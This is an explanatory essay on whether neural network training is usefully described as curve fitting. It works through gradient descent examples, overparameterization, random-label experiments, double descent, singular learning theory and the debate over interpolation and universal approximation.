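# Is neural network training usefully described as curve fitting?

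## What does it mean to call neural network training curve fitting?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. A computer repeatedly runs the function on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Image classifiers, translation programs and the large language models behind chatbots all get their parameters from some version of this process. People call it curve fitting because drawing the best line through a set of points also involves choosing numbers to reduce a difference. The technical name is regression, which means estimating how outputs depend on inputs by choosing a function's parameters to reduce its error on examples. The "curve" can have a complicated shape and many dimensions.

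Few specialists dispute that training a neural network resembles curve fitting, but they disagree about what follows from the resemblance. In *Machine Learning and Quantum Devices*, a set of lecture notes for physicists, Marquardt (2021) calls training "a more advanced example of curve fitting" but adds that it would be wrong to reduce it to only that. He compares it to the quantum physics of many particles, which in principle involves only Schrödinger's equation but in practice brings in new phenomena and needs new methods.

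### The parts of a training run

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients, all of them open to inspection. The architecture is the fixed form of the computation, written f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ the whole list of parameters. The dataset is a collection of inputs paired with desired outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The loss, L(θ), is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on those data. The learning rule is nearly always a form of gradient descent:

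θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The gradient ∇L contains the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, so subtracting a multiple of it moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice, the program estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

Each setting of a network's weights gives one function, so the architecture defines a class of functions, and training is a search through that class. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use this framing to separate two kinds of error. Empirical error is the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong, and true risk is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong. The difference between them is the generalization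 gap, and generalization means accuracy on inputs that were not in the training data. A lookup table that stores every training pair has zero empirical error but no answer for a new input. Nobody knows the source exactly, so practitioners can only estimate the true risk. They fit the training data and then measure the error on examples held back from training, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes.

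### A line fitted by hand

The smallest case has one parameter. Let f(x; w) = wx, a line through the origin, and let the data be (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5). The loss is the mean squared error:

L(w) = [(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)² + (3w − 5)²] / 3

The slope of the loss is (2/3)(14w − 23), where 14 is the sum of the squared inputs and 23 is the sum of each input times its output. If w starts at 0, every prediction is 0, the loss is 12.67 and the slope is −15.33. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step adds 0.05 × 15.33 to w, which gives w ≈ 0.77 and reduces the loss to 3.65. The second step gives 1.18 and the third 1.39. The best value is w = 23/14 ≈ 1.64, where the slope is zero, and each step closes about 47% of the remaining distance to it. The loss there is still 0.07, because no line through the origin passes through all three points. With a learning rate above roughly 0.21, each step would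 overshoot the best value and land farther from it than before, so w would diverge.

The fitted line predicts 6.57 at x = 4, an input outside the data. A low loss on three points does not show whether this prediction is good, because that depends on where the data came from.

The example also shows why "regression over parameters", a phrase people sometimes use for training, is confused. Training regresses outputs on inputs, y on x, by searching over parameters. *Differential Machine Learning* (Huge and Savine, 2020) makes this distinction in its notation for pricing financial derivatives. The price is the expected payoff Y given the state of the market X. Huge and Savine approximate it with a function of X and weights w, choosing the w that minimizes the mean squared difference from Y. The phrase is worth correcting because it shifts attention from the relation that the network estimates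 to the numbers that store the estimate.

### What a network adds to the line

A basic unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The commonest choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: max(0, z). With one input and K such units in a hidden layer between input and output, the network is

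f(x; θ) = c + a₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + a_K max(0, w_K x + b_K)

Each term is a hinge function, flat on one side of a kink and sloping on the other. The sum is a curve made of straight segments, the "piecewise-linear" curve described in Zack M. Davis's essay *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*.

Fitting with hinges, or with powers of x, is ordinary regression if the analyst chooses these building blocks, which statisticians call basis functions, in advance. If the analyst fixes a hinge's kink at x = 2, the data determine only the multiplier in front of the hinge. The problem is then as easy as fitting the line, because the error has one valley and a formula gives its bottom. In a network the wₖ and bₖ are parameters too, so training also moves the kinks. UCLA's *Neural Network and Deep Learning (Introduction)* describes the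 output layer as a linear model whose input functions are learned in training. The analyst loses the formula and the single valley but, according to Huge and Savine, gains resilience when the inputs have many dimensions, where hand-picked features fail.

A network with two hidden units can pass through all three points of the earlier example. The function 1 + max(0, x) + max(0, x − 2) gives exactly 2, 3 and 5. So does 2 + 2 max(0, x − 1.5), which the same network produces when the multiplier of one unit is zero. At x = 1.5, though, the first function gives 2.5 and the second gives 2. The network has seven parameters for three points and is overparameterized, meaning that it has more parameters than it needs to match every training example. Both functions have zero loss, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. If training tends to end at one of them, the reason lies in the form of the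 network, the starting values or the learning rule. A tendency to end at some functions rather than others that fit equally well is called inductive bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that for any data there are perfect fits that disagree elsewhere.

Marquardt notes that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any smooth function as closely as one likes. This describes the functions networks can represent, but not which one training will find. He also explains backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers to get every slope with about as much computation as running the network once. This makes the search practical with huge numbers of parameters, but it doesn't determine what the search finds.

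The regression habit of interpreting each parameter does not carry over to neural networks. In the line, w is the rise in y for each unit of x. A contributor to *Generalized linear neural network models* (2025), a discussion on a statisticians' blog, remarks that a network's parameters have no such natural interpretation and suggests judging uncertainty about them by its effect on predictions.

### Next-token prediction as regression

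A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as three tokens, "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). In the main phase of training, the input x is a stretch of text and the output y is the next token. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to y. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.61 when p is 0.01.

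Suppose a phrase occurs a hundred times in the training text, followed by "mat" sixty times and by "roof" forty times. If the network gives "mat" probability p and "roof" probability 1 − p, the average loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.6. Giving all the probability to the more common word would make the loss on every "roof" infinite. Minimizing this loss therefore fits a conditional probability distribution, the chances of each next token given the text before it. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, has a version for many outcomes that minimizes the same loss, but it uses a linear formula in place of the network.

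Next-token training is regression in the statistical sense, even though it predicts a category. Machine learning distinguishes classification from regression, but statisticians call both regression, according to the glossary of UBC MDS, a data science programme at the University of British Columbia. A passage that repeats a hundred times is unusual, however. Most long passages occur once or never, so a table of counts can't give useful probabilities for what follows them, and the probabilities that a model gives there depend on how it generalizes.

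### How statisticians received neural networks

In their textbook *Computer Age Statistical Inference*, Bradley Efron and Trevor Hastie recalled that statisticians first responded to neural networks with "What's the big deal?", seeing them as one more kind of nonlinear model. They granted that this might be true, but said that neural network researchers had solved problems on a far larger scale than statisticians were used to. Bienenstock and Geman (1994) were more suspicious. They wondered why neural modelling had grown so spectacularly when closely related work in statistics had met with much less enthusiasm, and suggested that some of the reasons rested on misconceptions.

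O'Connor (2008), in *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!*, reproduces Robert Tibshirani's joke glossary of machine learning terms and their statistical equivalents. It pairs "weights" with "parameters", "learning" with "fitting", and "generalization" with "test set performance". Wasserman, in *Rise of the Machines*, defines both machine learning and statistics as the science of learning from data.

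The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022) argues in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, uses old statistical words for a radically different process. He concedes that the mathematics and code are nearly identical to those of model fitting, but textbook statistics would lead him to expect different behavior. He would expect diminishing returns. If error shrinks with the square root of the data, a method that needs n examples to reach 90% accuracy needs about 3n more to reach 95%. He would also expect mixing data from several sources to make the job harder, and the choice of loss to matter a great deal. A student learning mathematics, by contrast, benefits from varied exercises, may grasp some ideas suddenly, and can reach much the same skill from different textbooks. Barak thinks large networks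 look more like the student. One of his better pieces of evidence comes from work with Bansal and Nakkiran, in which they joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the late layers of one trained with labels. The hybrid lost little accuracy, although the two networks were trained on losses that had almost nothing in common.

Barak's strongest example is a forecast that Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat made in 1992. They argued from the trade-off between bias and variance (a flexible model needs more data to constrain it) that general-purpose networks would be inadequate for hard perception problems unless designers built in the important properties by hand. The forecast was wrong, even though they reasoned competently from regression theory.

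Regression theory may still help explain neural networks, though experts disagree about how much of it carries over. Barak limits his complaint to "classical" statistics, as older textbooks explain it. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that much of the behaviour people find strange in networks also occurs outside deep learning, and that decades-old frameworks can explain it formally. But in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) write that a "fundamentally new principle" appears to be at work.

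### Three claims in one phrase

Much of the disagreement over "curve fitting" comes from people attacking a different claim from the one their opponents defend, so it helps to name each claim.

Taken literally, calling neural network training curve fitting means that training adjusts parameters to reduce error. This is correct for training on examples, and anyone can check it in the code. It describes learning by trial and reward less well, because nobody supplies the desired output.

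The explanatory claim is that knowledge of regression lets us predict what trained networks do. This claim can be wholly or partly false. John D. Cook's *From logistic regression to AI* cites a rule of thumb that a logistic regression needs at least ten events per parameter, so a clinical trial with 200 patients, one in five of whom have the outcome, supports a model with four parameters. Someone who applied this rule uncritically to an overparameterized network would predict failure. A defender of the claim can reply that modern regression theory has better rules, but then has to say which ones, preferably before the experiment, because the claim no longer predicts anything if every surprising result is called "regression" after the fact.

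The deflationary claim is that neural networks cannot have some ability or property, such as reasoning or understanding, because they are fitted models. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the writer Ted Chiang suggested "applied statistics" as the honest name for a field whose actual name wrongly implied sentience. Judea Pearl's complaint that deep learning is just curve fitting is narrower and concerns the difference between observing an association and knowing what an action would cause. Millière and Buckner use the term Redescription Fallacy for concluding that a system lacks a capacity merely because its workings can be described in humbler terms. The conclusion needs separate evidence that a system described that way cannot have the capacity. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, likewise accepts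 that engineers build language models by next-token prediction and objects only to the claim that the models are nothing more than next-token predictors.

The fact that a model was fitted to data doesn't show that it lacks an ability. A very small regression is another counterexample. If we fit y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to a few varied sums, such as 2 and 3 giving 5, the best weights are 1 and 1, and the fitted model correctly adds any two numbers, including numbers far larger than any in the data. This is an easy case because the chosen form already contains addition, and it doesn't support the idea that networks reason.

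A description of training is useful if it lets us correctly predict something that a rival description does not. The literal claim alone cannot pass this test because every serious rival shares it, including Barak's student picture and the programme of Simon and colleagues, who require any theory of deep learning to make falsifiable quantitative predictions. Regression passes easily for the one-parameter line. We can use it to predict the value of w after every step and an output of 6.57 at x = 4, where a lookup table gives no output. The test is harder to pass for the network with two hidden units, because knowing that training will drive its loss to zero is not enough to predict whether its output at x = 1.5 will be 2, 2.5 or something else.

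## Why can a network with more parameters than data still predict well?

Older statistics textbooks warn against models like the two-unit network above, which has seven parameters for three data points. The warning comes from the bias–variance trade-off. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and fitting the same kind of model to each. For a new input, the average squared error is

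bias² + variance + noise

The bias is the gap between the average prediction and the true value. The variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next, and the noise is scatter in the outputs that no model can predict. A straight line fitted to a curved relation has high bias, because it cannot match the curve, but low variance, because replacing a few points barely moves it. A high-degree polynomial has low bias and high variance. It can pass through every point, noise included, and it swings widely between them, so each training set gives a very different curve. As a modeller adds parameters, the error on new data should therefore fall while the bias shrinks, then rise once the variance dominates. Statisticians call the rising part overfitting. In *Fitting Elephants*, Mitra (2021) recalls a joke physicists tell about it, John von Neumann's remark that he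 could fit an elephant with four parameters.

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* compares a polynomial with a neural network of similar size. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points has about 450,000 degrees of freedom left over, and we should expect it to predict very badly. But a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, predicts well, and adding parameters usually improves its predictions.

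### Networks that fit random labels

A network can predict well even when it has enough freedom to match random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether a network has less freedom than its parameter count suggests. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a version of the Inception image network with 1,649,402 parameters. When they gave the 50,000 training images random labels, which removed any link between image and label, the network matched every label but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing gives. With the true labels, the same network again matched the whole training set and scored 85.75% on test images. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception matched 95.2% of the random labels.

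Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, parameter count and learning rule, so none of these can explain by itself why one run generalized and the other didn't. The network is also large enough to memorize the training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can match any outputs for n examples of d numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is 102,352 weights, a sixteenth of the number in Inception.

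The result undercuts the usual guarantee in statistical learning theory, which depends on the capacity of a class of functions, meaning how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is low, training error is probably close to test error. If the class can fit any labels, the theory gives no useful limit on the gap between the two. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the theorem remains true. It concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data, and a flexible class may still do well on particular sources without such a guarantee.

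Zhang and colleagues also compared architectures. Without regularization, which is any addition to training meant to discourage complicated fits, three networks of similar size matched all the true training labels:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% |

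The largest network did worst. Regularization mattered much less than architecture. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's score only to 89.05%.

A network trained on random labels still learns something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that the network's weights line up with the main directions in which the images vary, which explains why training on random labels first can help a network learn a later task.

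A model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well, as Mitra shows with a method that doesn't use a network. To predict at a point x, the method takes a weighted average of the outputs of the k nearest training points. A point at distance r from x gets the weight ln(R/r), where R is the distance from x to the (k+1)th nearest point. The weight grows without limit as r approaches zero, so the curve passes exactly through every training point. With 50 noisy points scattered around the line y = x and k = 20, the curve stays close to the line except for a narrow spike at each point, and few new inputs land on a spike. Mitra explains that the method's error approaches the lowest possible value as the amount of data grows, though he leaves open whether this is also true of deep networks. In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin find a similar division in high-dimensional linear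 regression, between a simple component that is useful for prediction and a spiky one that fits the noise.

### Double descent

If exact fits can be harmless, the U-shaped error curve must be incomplete. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) traced the curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first match all its training data. They fitted sums of randomly chosen wave functions to 10,000 MNIST images, adjusting only the multipliers. As they added functions, test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 functions, where the model could not classify digits at all. With more functions, the error fell again to below its earlier minimum, a pattern they named double descent.

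They found a similar curve for a network with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 images. The network has ten outputs per image, one for each digit, so it has 40,000 numbers to match. The threshold appeared at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to the choice among exact fits. At the threshold, the model has essentially one way to match the data, even if the resulting curve is contorted. Beyond the threshold, many curves fit, and a larger model contains smoother ones. They illustrate this by fitting ten points on a plane with hinge functions whose kinks they fixed at random. With 40 hinges, an exact fit needs multipliers with a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares, here scaled for the number of hinges) of at least about 695. With 4,000 hinges, this minimum drops to about 159, and the corresponding curve looks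 smoother.

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the finding to modern deep networks in 2019. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong, for up to 4,000 passes through the data, according to *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024). Error showed a double descent both as the networks grew and as training went on. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that the effect is most prominent with label noise and weaker when training stops early. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. The peak is therefore a poor guide to ordinary practice, where engineers rarely train at the threshold on badly labelled data until the fit is exact.

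### The same behaviour in linear regression

A linear model with more parameters than data can also fit the data exactly in many ways. For example, if the only data point has input x = (1, 2) and output y = 5, the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits it exactly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all satisfy this, but for the new input (2, 1) they predict 10, 7 and 4.

Gradient descent on the squared error converges to one of them. The gradient is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.05, the first step reaches (0.5, 1), the second reaches (0.75, 1.5), and each later step halves the remaining distance to (1, 2). This is the exact solution with the smallest norm, √5, compared with 5 for (5, 0). The loss has no term that penalizes large weights, so this result comes from the starting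 point and the direction of the steps. If training starts from (4, −2) instead, it ends at (5, 0).

Zhang and colleagues give the general argument. When linear regression starts with all weights at zero, stochastic gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to them, so the weights are always a linear combination of those inputs. Only one weight vector of this form fits the data exactly, and it has the smallest norm of any exact fit.

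Linear regression also has a double descent, which we can calculate. Suppose that there are n examples and p weights, that the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and that the output noise has variance 1. The average test error due to noise is p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) for the minimum-norm solution when p is above n + 1. With 100 examples this gives:

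| Weights | Average test error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about 100 weights, the model has about as many equations to satisfy as unknowns, and satisfying them often requires weights with very large values. With 1,000 weights, it can spread the noise thinly, but the same spreading makes the minimum-norm solution miss nine-tenths of the true signal (measured by its squared size). Extra weights help overall only if noise is the bigger problem or the new inputs carry useful information.

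The same formula shows how more data can make a model worse, which is the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). For a model with 100 weights, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 98 raises the noise error from 1.02 to 98.

Skalse's contrast between polynomials and networks therefore needs a qualification. A commenter on his essay pointed out that polynomial regression shows double descent on many tasks. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson goes further by adding a penalty to the loss that grows with the power of x, such as γʲwⱼ² for the coefficient of xʲ. With γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalized 1,024 times as heavily as the same coefficient on the constant term. The polynomial then uses high powers only when it needs them to fit the data. Wilson's 150th-degree version gives a reasonable fit to both simple and complicated data,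 and can also fit pure noise perfectly, as Zhang's networks did. However, Wilson wrote in his polynomial's preference by hand, whereas a network's preference is a by-product of its architecture and training.

### Why the raw count misleads

The number of parameters is a poor measure of flexibility even in small models. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter and infinite capacity. We can match any pattern of yes-or-no labels on as many suitably placed points as we like by making α large enough.

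Curth and colleagues proposed a different way to count parameters in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023). In linear regression and many other methods, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs. The sum of the squared weights measures how strongly noise in the training data affects the prediction, and multiplying it by the number of training examples gives an effective number of parameters. For example, a method that averages the 10 nearest of 1,000 examples gives each of those 10 a weight of 0.1, so it has 1,000 × 10 × 0.01 = 100 effective parameters.

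For the regressions in the table above, this measure gives about 102 effective parameters on new inputs with 50 weights and about 11 with 1,000 weights, so the larger model is less flexible on those inputs. When error is plotted against effective parameters, the second descent becomes part of the classical U shape. Curth and colleagues made this argument for several methods in which Belkin and colleagues had reported double descent. One was random forests, which average many decision trees. Belkin and colleagues plotted their error against the number of leaves on each tree until the trees fitted perfectly, and then against the number of trees. Adding leaves makes the forest more flexible, but averaging more trees makes it smoother.

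Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this work doesn't address deep learning. A network that learns its own features has no fixed formula for the weight of each training output, so the classical curve is well supported for regression with fixed features but only a plausible guide elsewhere.

### Singular learning theory

Another way to correct the count comes from Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, whose singular learning theory treats training as Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner begins with a probability for every setting of the parameters and revises these probabilities as data arrive. For ordinary models with d parameters, a standard approximation ranks solutions by

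nL + (d/2) ln n

where n is the number of examples, L the average loss, and a lower total is better. The second term is the penalty for complexity. The derivation assumes that every change of parameters changes the function, which is false for neural networks. If we double the weights going into a ReLU unit and halve the weight coming out, the function stays the same. Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 with a learning coefficient, λ, which is smaller where more such changes are possible.

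Daniel Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, describes the simplest case in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Near a minimum where the loss behaves like a sum of ten squares, one for each parameter, λ is 10/2 = 5. If only eight of the ten parameters affect the loss, λ is 4. With 50,000 examples, this lowers the penalty from 54 to 43. The coefficient can differ between solutions in the same network, so a learner may favor a less accurate solution at first and switch later. If one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ lower by 10, the learner favors it until there are about 9,100 examples, after which its higher loss outweighs its smaller penalty.

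Skalse objects that a low λ means many nearby parameter settings give much the same function, not that the function is simple. Whether they do depends on how the designer mapped parameters to functions. He describes a model with 15 parameters that can express any polynomial up to degree four. He argues that, given the single data point (1, 1), the theory favours x⁴ over the constant 1, although the constant is the more sensible guess. Murfet, replying in the comments, wasn't sure how the coefficients compare in an earlier version of that example, but agreed that someone could build a model of the kind Skalse has in mind.

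Their exchange narrowed the disagreement. Murfet separated the question of how any overparameterized model can generalize from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first and is far from answering the second. In the theory, expected error is roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν is another quantity from the theory. This reduces the second question to why L₀, λ and ν are small for networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that the reduction is worthwhile. Murfet also says in the interview that nobody has rigorously justified the step from Bayesian inference to training by gradient descent.

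Skalse prefers to study the map from parameters to functions directly. According to the research he draws on, randomly chosen weights produce simple functions exponentially more often than complicated ones, and gradient descent behaves roughly like random sampling from the weights that fit the data. A commenter disputed the claim about gradient descent, pointing out that small networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize their examples.

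### The dispute over simplicity

Skalse's explanation and Wilson's both end in the same place: training prefers simple functions, and simple functions predict well. The older theory that Wilson relies on includes a bound that, with probability 1 − δ, limits a classifier's error on new data to at most

training error + √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where C is roughly the number of bits needed to store the trained model after compression. The number of parameters doesn't appear, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if it compresses well.

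For ordinary image datasets, the bound is informative only if the network can be compressed heavily. Inception's 1.65 million parameters, stored at 32 bits each, take up about 53 million bits. With 50,000 images, the second term is then about 19, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Compressing the network to 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, would reduce the term to about 0.26. Researchers have obtained informative bounds for much larger models, including language models, which are trained on far more data.

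Sterkenburg and colleagues think this still leaves a gap. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction without an assumption about the data. Wilson's bound is informative only when the functions that fit are also compressible under a coding scheme chosen beforehand, and whether real data allow this is what needs explaining. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the function. In the example with two weights, suppose we record the second input in units a tenth the size, so that the data point becomes (1, 20). Neither choice of units is simpler in itself, but gradient descent from zero, which again finds the smallest exact fit, now predicts about 2.5 for the same new input instead of 4.

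A commenter on Zack Davis's *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* asked which notion of simplicity makes noisy sparse parity complicated and protein folding simple. In noisy sparse parity, the input is a long string of bits, and the output indicates whether a few of them, at fixed but unknown positions, contain an odd number of ones. A small fraction of the outputs are wrong. A tiny circuit can compute the rule, yet neural networks struggle to learn it. Protein folding means predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Scientists searched for regularities for decades, and neural networks learned the task from noisy data.

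Davis replied that parity may be harder than it sounds, and protein folding easier, since evolution solved it. He added that a small circuit needn't be easy to find among the many alternatives. Arithmetic supports him on parity. If three of 1,000 input bits matter, there are about 166 million possible triples, and 28 bits are enough to specify the right one, so the rule is extremely simple by the measure in Wilson's bound. But a guess with two of the three positions right predicts no better than a coin toss, so a method that works by small improvements gets almost no sign that it is close.

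Description length can therefore help explain why a simple function predicts well once training has found it, but we can't use it to predict whether training will find it. A measure that did both would have to account for how training searches. Murfet makes a related distinction: the learning coefficient concerns what it takes to refine a solution within a given model, while description length ignores the search. Neither he nor Wilson offers a measure that would have ranked the two tasks correctly in advance.

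### Which regression picture survives

Linear regression and neural networks can both predict well with more parameters than data points, even when they fit noisy data exactly. The rule of thumb that this can't happen fails for both, so its failure gives no reason to think that networks aren't doing regression.

A better version of the curve-fitting description includes which of the possible exact fits training selects, and it has led to at least one correct prediction about networks. Belkin and colleagues reasoned that a network would need about as many parameters as it has training outputs to match before it could fit them exactly, and they found the threshold there.

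The test accuracies of Zhang's three networks are harder to predict by treating training as curve fitting. Someone would have to work out which exact fit each architecture tends to produce and why Inception's fit works better on photographs. In the example with two weights, algebra gives the fit before training starts, but no one has a comparable general formula for networks that learn their own features.

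## Does a trained network only interpolate between its training examples?

Critics often say that neural networks only interpolate, but the word has two meanings. In research on double descent, a model interpolates if it matches every training example, as Zhang's Inception network did with both true and random labels. In the older meaning, a model interpolates when it predicts at a point between known points, and extrapolates when it predicts beyond them. A model can interpolate in one sense but not the other. The line fitted by hand missed all three of its training points, yet it gave a prediction at x = 4, beyond all of them. The critics are talking about new inputs, so "interpolation" below means prediction between known points, and "exact fitting" means matching the training data.

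### Between the points in many dimensions

With one input, a new point lies between the training points if it falls within their range. The usual extension to more inputs is the convex hull, which for two inputs is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it.

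*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that networks hardly ever interpolate by that definition. It cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion points, and a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions.

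A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction. With 50,000 training images, a new image from the same source has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of setting a new maximum or minimum in a direction chosen in advance. But every weighted combination of pixels is a direction, and with thousands of pixels, the new image is nearly always more extreme than every training image in at least one of them.

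One reply, associated with François Chollet, is that photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. If they vary mainly in a few respects, such as pose and lighting, they lie near a curved surface with few dimensions, and a network might interpolate along that surface. Balestriero and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The number of examples needed to enclose new points still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve.

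A circle shows why the hull is a poor test for interpolation along a curve or surface. No point on a circle lies inside the hull of other points on it. Still, if the circle is well sampled, a new point has a close neighbour on each side, and averaging the outputs of those neighbours is interpolation in the ordinary sense. The experiment therefore leaves open whether networks interpolate that way.

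Another reply is that interpolation happens in the network's internal representation of the images. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 internal features of an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, picked some at random, and measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Test images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
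| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Training the network made little difference on ImageNet. With random weights, the figures there were 91%, 30% and 3%.

These results refute the claim that networks work only inside the hull, but they are weak evidence that networks go beyond their data in any interesting way. A program that copies the label of the most similar training image would also be "extrapolating" on nearly every test image. Distance from the hull also matters. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull "ultimately useless" as a test when there are more dimensions than data points. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that a point's position relative to the hull does not indicate how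 well a model will perform there, and they ask for better geometric definitions.

### Why universal approximation explains little

The best-known theorem about what networks can do is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and two other groups proved almost simultaneously in 1989. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance ε above zero, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of the function everywhere in the region. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) reports that later work extended the result to any continuous nonlinearity that isn't a polynomial.

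Mukherjee and Talukdar's simplest proof, for one input between 0 and 1, approximates a function with a staircase. Suppose the function never changes faster than C units per unit of input. To keep the error within ε, the proof divides the interval into C/ε steps and assigns a hidden unit to each. The unit switches on where its step begins and moves the output to the function's value there. If C = 1 and ε = 0.01, this takes 100 units. This network is a lookup table with 100 entries, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a network has found a rule or stored values.

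The proof uses the function's true values, whereas training uses only examples. The theorem also applies only within the chosen region. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials have the same approximation property, but that is no reason to expect good predictions from Skalse's polynomial of degree 500,000.

Nor does the theorem limit the size of the network, which can become absurd as the number of inputs grows. This is the curse of dimensionality. Suppose we know only that a function of d inputs has r bounded derivatives. To approximate every such function within ε, using parameters that vary continuously with the function, we need

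n ≳ ε^(−d/r)

parameters, where ≳ means "at least, apart from a constant factor". With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, ten inputs need about 10⁵ parameters and a hundred inputs need about 10⁵⁰.

The bound comes from counting bumps. On a function with r bounded derivatives, a bump of width h can be about hʳ high, so a bump of width ε^(1/r) can be about ε high, which is roughly the allowed error. About ε^(−d/r) of these bumps fit side by side. Each can point up or down independently of the others, and the parameters have to encode the direction of every bump.

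Networks with a few million parameters classify images with thousands of inputs, so the functions they learn must be far from the worst case. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe one such class of functions, which Andrew Barron identified in 1993. If a certain measure of a function's high-frequency content is bounded, a network with a single hidden layer of m units can approximate it with an average error that shrinks like 1/√m, whatever the number of inputs.

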